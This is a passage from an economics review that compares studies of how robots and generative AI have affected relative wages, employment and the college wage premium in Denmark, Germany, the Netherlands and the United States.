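*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2021) matched 454 Danish firms that adopted robots with similar firms that had not. The adopters raised output by 20 percent and spent 20 percent less on production workers, such as welders and assemblers. Their total wage bill still rose by 8 percent because they spent more on technicians, engineers and researchers.

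Humlum then used these results to build a model of the whole Danish economy and compared it with a version without robots. In the model, robots lowered the real wages of production workers in manufacturing by 5.4 percent, raised those of tech workers by 3.3 percent and raised the average real wage by 0.8 percent. About 95 percent of workers gained slightly over their remaining working lives, while production workers in manufacturing lost up to 6 percent. Of the robot studies, this one most closely matches the clerks' economy, because one group's wages fell, another's rose and the average rose slightly.

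Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, combined Dutch tax records with customs data on robot imports from 2009 to 2020. Only 218 of almost 47,000 firms adopted robots, but they were large. After adoption, pay fell by about 5.4 percent for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by about 3.4 percent for everyone else in the firm. When competitors' robot use rose by one standard deviation, firms without robots lost 4.4 percent of their value added and 6 percent of their hours worked.

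| Study | What it compares | Workers most exposed to robots | Others, or the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, US | Areas, per extra robot per 1,000 workers | Larger losses in blue-collar jobs | −0.42% (average) |
| Dauth and colleagues, Germany | Areas, per extra robot per 1,000 workers | −0.11% (manufacturing) | +0.09% (other sectors) |
| Humlum, Denmark | The economy with and without robots | −5.4% | +0.8% (average) |
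| Acemoglu and colleagues, Netherlands | Firms before and after adoption | −5.4% | +3.4% (others) |

The figures for Denmark and the Netherlands are identical by coincidence, since the Danish figure is a loss across the whole economy and the Dutch figure is a change inside a few firms.

In all four studies, workers whose tasks robots took over lost ground relative to other workers. The results for average pay differ, partly because the studies compare different things. A study of firms that adopt robots counts the sales they win from rivals but leaves out the rivals' losses, so its results tend to look favourable. A study of local areas captures more of those losses but misses gains that spread across the country, such as cheaper cars. A negative local estimate for the United States is therefore compatible with a small national gain, though it does not show that there was one.

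Dauth and colleagues copied the American design, so differences in method cannot explain the gap between Germany and the United States. Institutions may explain some of it. The loss of manufacturing jobs was about three times as large in German districts with few union members as in those with many, although both estimates are imprecise. Where robots were more common, workers were also more likely to stay at their original plant, and this effect was twice as strong in the more unionised districts.

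The findings on education also differ. In the United States, automation seems to explain most of the growing wage gap between graduates and other workers. In Germany, robots affected workers with and without degrees in much the same way, but widened the gap between similar workers who kept their place at the plant and those who did not.

### How far changing occupation helps

In Humlum's model, the real wage of manufacturing production workers would have fallen by about 40 percent if nobody had been able to change occupation. This is about eight times the loss he estimates, so most of the adjustment came from people leaving production work or never entering it. In the clerks' economy, letting clerks become carers also reduced the wage loss, but by less.

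Fan's estimate for American occupations is much lower, a recovery of about 20 percent, possibly because the technologies in that study also hit neighbouring occupations. Robots took over a narrow set of factory tasks, which left workers many other occupations to move into. Humlum also speculates that Denmark's generous retraining subsidies made switching easier.

The losses in Denmark fall mainly on older production workers. Younger workers have fewer specialised skills to lose and more years to benefit from moving into technical work.

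### Did productivity rise?

The evidence that robots raise productivity is weaker than the evidence on relative wages. Dutch firms that adopted robots produced about 15 percent more with 4 percent more hours, but they also used more capital and took business from competitors, so the figures do not measure TFP. Dauth and colleagues cite Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and had no effect on total employment. This is better evidence because gains and losses among firms in the same industry cancel out.

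Estimates for whole economies come from models. Humlum estimates a small rise in average real wages, 0.8 percent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a small rise in TFP, 3.4 percent. Both models assume that firms adopt machines because they lower costs, so some gain is built in. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later paper on rents drops part of this assumption, and almost all of the gain disappears.

### Why average pay can hold up in a shrinking occupation

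Routine occupations have lost many jobs, but their average pay has often not fallen, as with accounting clerks. Expertise is one explanation, and another is that the people who leave an occupation differ from those who stay.

Suppose 50 of the 100 clerks each produce 0.8 units of work and earn 0.8, while the other 50 each produce 1.2 and earn 1.2, so average pay is 1. Software then lowers the value of a unit of clerical work by 10 percent, and the first group now earns 0.72 each and the second 1.08.

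| Who leaves | Clerks left | Average pay | Change in average | Change for each clerk who stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0.90 | −10% | −10% |
| 40 of the slower clerks | 60 | 1.02 | +2% | −10% |
| 40 of the faster clerks | 60 | 0.78 | −22% | −10% |

The same fall in the value of clerical work can therefore appear as a rise in average pay or as a fall of more than a fifth. Average pay can rise without any dismissals, because when firms stop hiring, the occupation has fewer young workers, who usually earn least. Something similar happened in German manufacturing, where young people entering the labour market bore most of the job losses. Dauth and colleagues adjust for age, sex and education when they compare pay across districts, but warn that the results need caution because they observe wages only for people who have jobs.

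### Following the same workers

Comparing each worker with his or her own past avoids this problem. Guido Matias Cortes did this in 2016 for American routine workers, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed the same families since 1968. He found that people left routine jobs from both ends of the ability range. The more able tended to move into professional and managerial work and the less able into manual service jobs. These departures could move the average wage in routine jobs in either direction. But the workers who stayed had slower wage growth than people who stayed in other kinds of work, so their relative pay fell, as the model predicts.

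When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each worker's pay in the Dutch data with the same worker's pay at other times, the fall for routine blue-collar workers shrank from 5.4 percent to 0.8 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gain for other workers shrank from 3.4 to 1.5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about half of the original effects to differences between workers, but these figures imply that about three quarters of the gap between the two groups disappears. The remaining loss of about 2.3 percent relative to colleagues in the same firm is statistically significant.

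Firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do. This mix changed little after the robots arrived, so the robots did not cause most of these differences between workers. Anyone comparing only average pay would have attributed the existing gap to the robots.

Comparing workers with their own past also has a weakness, because people who lose their jobs have no wage to record. The Dutch wage estimates therefore cover only those still in work. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, which limits this problem, but the estimates may understate the effects under looser rules.

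Dauth and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up everything a worker earned over 20 years, including years with little or no work. They followed about 720,000 people who were aged 22 to 44 and worked in manufacturing in 1994. On average, robots hardly changed their earnings. Those who stayed at their plant gained, usually after moving to a different occupation there with more analytical work. Workers who had to change plant or industry, or leave manufacturing, lost a good deal and did not easily recover. This fits the model only if the retained workers are no longer counted in their old occupation, because many machine operators who lost their tasks moved to other occupations.

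Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the US telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that made the change at different times. Most of the operator jobs disappeared, but young women who entered the labour market afterwards were no less likely to have work, because clerical and service jobs grew, including some new kinds of work.

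The women who were already operators did worse. A decade after the change, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. Women usually changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to link their records from one census to the next. The average pay of telephone operators would not show these losses, because the women who lost most had left the occupation.

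## Evidence from generative AI

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have studied whether generative AI has changed relative pay. Too little time has passed for them to measure lost tasks as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for computers and robots. Most instead use estimates of AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up, and check whether pay in more exposed occupations has fallen relative to pay in less exposed ones since 2022.

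Two large American studies of this kind reach different results. One finds lower pay but no job losses, while the other finds fewer jobs for young people but hardly any change in pay. A Danish study that measured actual use of AI finds neither lower pay nor fewer jobs.

### Lower pay for the same jobs

In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar and colleagues studied American industries that depend on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. They compared occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure.

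In the official wage survey, median real pay in the highly exposed occupations was 4.9 percent lower in 2025 than if it had kept pace with pay in the less exposed ones. Pay trends in the two groups did not differ systematically before 2022, and there was no detectable change in employment afterwards. The same pattern appears in the clerks' economy when nobody can change occupation. In that economy, a task loss of only about 5 percent if λ is 1, or about 2.5 percent if λ is 0.5, would lower relative pay by 4.9 percent.

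Azar and colleagues also used data from Revelio, a company that collects online CVs and job advertisements. In these data, by mid-2026, the same difference in exposure was associated with 8.7 percent lower pay in job advertisements and 10.8 percent lower starting pay. *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility*, an article in IESE Insight, which is published by the business school where two of the three economists work, attributes the larger figures to pay for new jobs responding to the market faster than pay in existing ones.

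Timing probably does not explain the whole difference. In the Revelio data, about 16 percent of workers left their employer each year before ChatGPT, so three years of replacements would change at most about 40 percent of the staff. If new hires earned 6 percent less and nobody else's pay changed, average pay would fall by roughly 2.4 percent, half the official figure. Either existing staff's pay fell behind too, or the two sources measure different things.

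By 2026, starting pay had fallen 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level positions. The estimated fall for senior positions was 1.8 percent, but the true change could easily be zero. Workers over 40 in junior positions lost at least as much as younger ones, so rank seems to matter more than age. The overall fall of 10.8 percent is larger than the fall at any rank, so part of it may come from a shift towards lower-ranked jobs among the new positions, or from differences in which firms enter each calculation.

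The size of the official-survey estimate depends on how occupations are weighted. Azar and colleagues give extra weight to occupations whose exposure is unusual for jobs of their kind, which makes the more and less exposed groups easier to compare. Without these weights, the effect shrinks by almost three quarters, to a little over 1 percent. Calculating the weights another way raises it to nearly 7 percent. The effect is negative in every case. The gap in the official data also narrowed from 6.7 percent in 2024 to 4.9 percent in 2025, although AI systems improved a great deal in that year.

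An earlier version of the research, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), compared whole firms instead of occupations. Starting pay in the more exposed firms fell by 6.3 percent for junior workers and 5.9 percent for mid-level workers. Both versions find that junior workers lost most, but the mid-level loss is much smaller in the newer one.

### Did employers gain power over pay?

Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to move to another employer. Azar and colleagues estimate that the rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, while the rate at which people left work altogether barely changed. Workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay, especially in highly exposed occupations, which gives employers more power to hold pay down.

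Azar and colleagues use a standard formula to translate these estimates into pay, but only as an illustration. On that calculation, pay fell from about 91 to 85 percent of marginal product for workers in the most exposed fifth of the sample, and from about 79 to 73 percent for those in the least exposed fifth. Employers' extra power would then have cut pay by about 6 percent in the most exposed group and 7 percent in the least exposed, so it cannot explain why exposed workers fell behind. Lower demand for their work is a better explanation, and Azar and colleagues accept that it could also have reduced job moves.

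### Fewer young workers at the same pay

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and followed employment by age.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

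Firms made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell everywhere, and at least as much in exposed occupations as in others.

Base pay changed little. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs in every age group. Starting pay for young hires was unrelated to exposure. For older hires it rose slightly faster in exposed occupations, the opposite of what Azar and colleagues found. ADP's measure of base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are often a large part of pay in the most exposed occupations.

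Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that wages may be slow to adjust. In that case the payroll data resemble the clerks' economy with a fixed wage, where software removed jobs, and the survey data resemble the version with a flexible wage, where it cut pay. They also suggest that AI may be automating expert tasks in some jobs and simple ones in others, so the effects on pay cancel out.

One of their tests comes closer to the model's distinction between automation and better tools. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often people in each occupation use its AI system, Claude, to do a task for them and how often they use it to help with the task. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percent lower. Assistance was not associated with such a decline, and it was associated with about 2 percent higher employment among workers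 in their forties.

These results may not hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers widened by 13 percentage points in the ADP payroll data but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. A change in the survey's weights explains some of the difference, and some young people may also have found exposed jobs with employers outside the ADP sample.

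### Measuring use instead of exposure

An occupation can be highly exposed to AI without anyone in it using it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) therefore surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about their use of AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, accountants and software developers.

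Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than similar colleagues who did not use them where the employer encouraged use, and 4 percent more where it did not, but these gaps were just as large before ChatGPT existed. After its release, users' pay and hours moved in line with those of non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day gained no more than anyone else.

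In Denmark, as in the United States, young workers' share of employment in exposed occupations fell. The Danish share fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, from about 8 percent, and it fell no faster in workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could account for at most 0.14 points of the decline. They suspect it was caused by wider economic conditions, or by firms that stopped hiring in anticipation of AI before using it.

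Finding no pay difference between users and non-users does not by itself contradict the task model. In the clerks' economy, software lowered all clerks' pay equally, so comparing clerks who used it with those who did not would have shown no difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also looked at whole occupations. The 11 occupations received about 20 percent of all Danish earnings both before and after chatbots arrived, whereas in the clerks' economy the clerks' share of all pay fell from 50 to 43 percent. Among non-users, 99.5 percent said that AI had not affected their earnings. This is good evidence that Danish workers had lost few tasks by the end of 2024, but it doesn't cover the period since, when AI agents have taken on longer pieces of work.

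The survey does show that by December 2024, users had shifted more of their hours into new occupations than non-users had, a difference of about 4 percent of a full-time job. Users who switched mostly moved into IT support and office work, which require no formal qualification, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have supplied some of the knowledge that newcomers lacked, as Autor and Thompson's argument about barriers to entry would predict, but people often change occupation because they have found a better job.

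### Why the results differ

| Study | Who was compared | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, official survey to 2025 | All staff in office-based industries, by exposure | −4.9% | No detectable change |
| Azar and colleagues, Revelio to June 2026 | New jobs in the same industries, by exposure | −8.7% posted, −10.8% starting | Fewer moves between employers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, payrolls to June 2026 | Staff of ADP's client firms, by exposure | Little difference | −19% at ages 22–25 |
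| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark to 2024 | Users and non-users in 11 occupations | No effect above 2% | No effect above 2% |

Azar and colleagues' two estimates differ partly because one covers new hires and the other all staff, but this can't explain their disagreement with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who also looked at new hires. Differences in how the two groups measured pay may matter more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ADP's records of what firms actually pay, while Azar and colleagues use Revelio's estimates of starting pay, which are based on job title, employer, location and rank and draw on advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey. If AI changes what a junior analyst earns in a particular firm, Revelio's estimate may miss the change or exaggerate it. Azar and colleagues checked their result with advertised pay, which doesn't have to be estimated,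 and still found a fall. However, advertised pay is what firms offer, which may differ from what they pay, and only some firms publish it.

The studies also cover different industries. Azar and colleagues left out factories, shops and hospitals, and among office industries they found clear effects only in information, finance and professional services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an ADP sample with a larger share of manufacturing than the country as a whole. Averaging over many kinds of firm could hide a fall in pay that occurs in only a few industries, but they do not report pay by industry in a way that would show whether it does.

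Exposure also does not distinguish between a machine that replaces a clerk and one that helps the clerk work faster. Not every study based on exposure finds lower pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in more exposed occupations and unemployment hardly changed. This could happen if early chatbots mostly made people faster at tasks they kept and demand for their work was elastic.

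### Remote work, interest rates and older trends

Many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, and remote work may make firms less willing to hire beginners, because beginners learn from the people around them. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work removes much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

Both American teams checked whether remote work explained their results. Azar and colleagues scored occupations by how many advertisements offered remote work before ChatGPT. Controlling for this score reduces the pay effect in the official survey by about a sixth and slightly increases the effect on starting pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a similar control reduced the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, from 18 to 15 percent. They also found the decline in jobs that people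 cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The team followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI exposure, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so firms that borrow to expand may have stopped hiring because of rates rather than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changed their estimate, and the employment gap kept growing after rates had peaked and started to fall. Their sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software firms.

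Azar and colleagues have a stronger answer because they compare occupations within the same firm and year. A bank that cut all its starting salaries when interest rates rose would not affect their result. They also compared the same broad occupation across firms and cities where its detailed jobs differed in exposure, and found a larger fall in starting pay. A shock that affected only the exposed jobs within a firm could still distort their result.

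A third objection is that the decline started too early for generative AI to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Morgan Frank and four co-authors, and find earlier movements in their own data. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, returning the gap to about its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. The other 17 points came later. A return to normal would have stopped in 2022, but another cause that began around then would produce much the same pattern as AI.

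Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall in young people's employment. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and students who were at school or college during the pandemic may have learned less. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated fall, from about 18 to 9 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this control may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case the larger estimate is better, but the smaller one is better if graduates' job prospects worsened for reasons unrelated to AI.

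### The Apollo estimate

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, report in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wages grew 6.7 percent more slowly after 2022 in occupations highly exposed to AI, with no loss of jobs. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

The 6.7 percent estimate is based on very few highly exposed occupations. Edlich and Slok used records of what people do with Claude and counted an occupation as highly exposed if its exposure score was at least 0.5, meaning that people had used Claude for about half of its tasks or more. Only 11 of their 321 occupations met that cutoff. The effect drops to 1.9 percent with a cutoff of 0.4, and to 1.7 percent, no longer distinguishable from zero, with a cutoff of 0.6. Most of the 6.7 percent comes from the four occupations that scored between 0.5 and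 0.6. If AI were lowering pay, the occupations that used it most should show the largest fall, so this pattern counts against their interpretation.

Among the five most exposed occupations, only computer programmers had lower real pay in 2024 than in 2022. The other four, customer service representatives, data-entry clerks, medical records specialists and market research analysts, each gained between 2 and 3 percent, more than the average occupation in the sample. The 24 percent fall that Edlich and Slok report for service workers appears to depend on one occupation, because medical transcriptionists are the only one of the 11 that the official codes place among service jobs.

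### What economists make of the evidence

In September 2026 CNBC asked several economists about these results. According to a Chinese-language summary by 凤凰网, *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute thought that AI could well be holding down pay in some jobs but that Apollo's sample was too small to show it. Technology companies' earlier overhiring and their weaker demand for programmers after the pandemic could also explain slow pay growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same decline among young workers when they left out computer occupations, and an only slightly smaller one when they left out technology firms.

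Zipperer also gave an example like that of the clerks and carers. If AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies can spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand for other workers. Programmers' relative pay then falls partly because other workers' pay rises. Exposure studies cannot measure how much of a 4.9 percent fall in relative pay comes from other workers' pay rising.

Daron Acemoglu said there was still no convincing evidence that AI had noticeably changed the pay of any industry or group. Many occupations did not yet use specialised AI tools, and he thought some estimates of how much work AI had replaced were too high. But he saw growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. He expected the United States to adjust mostly through lower pay rather than lost jobs, because people there change jobs easily and have a weak safety net. That expectation fits the results of Azar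 and colleagues better than those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. David Autor repeated the argument of *Expertise* that exposure alone cannot predict whether pay will rise or fall.

### The college premium

American workers with a college degree earned about 39 percent more than those with only a high-school diploma in 1980 and 79 percent more in 2000, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?*. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, attributes the rise after 1980 to computers, which increased demand for college graduates, and to slower growth in the number of graduates. In the task model, computers and robots widened the gap because most of the tasks they took over had been done by people without degrees.

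The same mechanism should narrow the wage gap between graduates and other workers if new technology automates graduates' tasks. The clerks with a bookkeeping certificate, for example, lost part of their wage advantage over carers when software took over their simple tasks, unless demand for clerical work was very elastic. Many of the occupations most exposed to language models, such as analysts, lawyers and programmers, employ a lot of graduates.

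Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín tested this in a separate paper, *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, whose abstract appeared on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. They estimate that the college wage premium fell from 0.626 log points in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, which means graduates went from earning about 87 percent more than other workers to about 78 percent more. Using the older model of skilled and unskilled workers, they calculate that relative demand for graduates also fell over these years, the first sustained fall in a series that starts in 1914.

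By 2026, an occupation with full exposure had wages about 8 percent lower, relative to one with no exposure, than if the two had kept pace since 2022. Graduates work in more exposed occupations on average, and the difference accounts for about 28 percent of the fall in the premium. These figures imply an exposure gap of about 0.17 between graduates and others, on a scale from 0 to 1:

0.28 × (0.626 − 0.575) = 0.014

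0.014 / 0.086 = 0.17

(The 0.086 is the wage effect of full exposure in log points.)

The remaining 72 percent of the fall has other causes, and the three economists describe their result as noncausal. Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract, does not think AI is driving the change.

The premium had also stopped rising long before ChatGPT. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) attributes this mainly to slower growth in the demand for skills, using data that end in 2023. In the model in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026), the premium rises when firms create new technologies quickly, and it starts to reverse in the 2010s because the pace had slowed in the 2000s. Katz also says American wage inequality has narrowed modestly over about the last ten years. Generative AI may have sped up a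 decline that was already starting, but a comparison of 2022 with 2026 cannot show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

Some evidence suggests that AI also lowers the value of schooling within exposed occupations. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares the most and least exposed quarters of occupations in American survey data up to June 2026. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling raised pay by about 7.5 percent in the most exposed quarter. That return then fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed quarter, which over four years of college lowers a graduate's pay advantage from about 35 to 32 percent. The paper finds no break at the start of the pandemic, so the pandemic is a less likely explanation. An effect within occupations would add to the 28 percent, which counts only differences in exposure between graduates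 and others.

They explain the fall by dividing knowledge into what people can write down and teach, which AI now supplies easily, and what they learn only by doing the job. The second kind becomes more valuable when the first is plentiful. Consistent with this, the return to experience rose for people early in their careers and fell for those with more than about 18 years of it. By their estimates, a worker with 18 years of experience gained roughly 3 percent relative to a new entrant. The pay gap between graduates and other workers can therefore narrow while the gap between experienced and inexperienced workers in the same office widens.

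A smaller college premium also does not mean that people without degrees are better off. Carers gained in the worked example, but real wages and salaries in the United States fell by 0.4 percent in the year to June 2026, according to official figures in the CNBC report. Part of any recent narrowing may therefore come from graduates doing worse, with little gain for anyone else.
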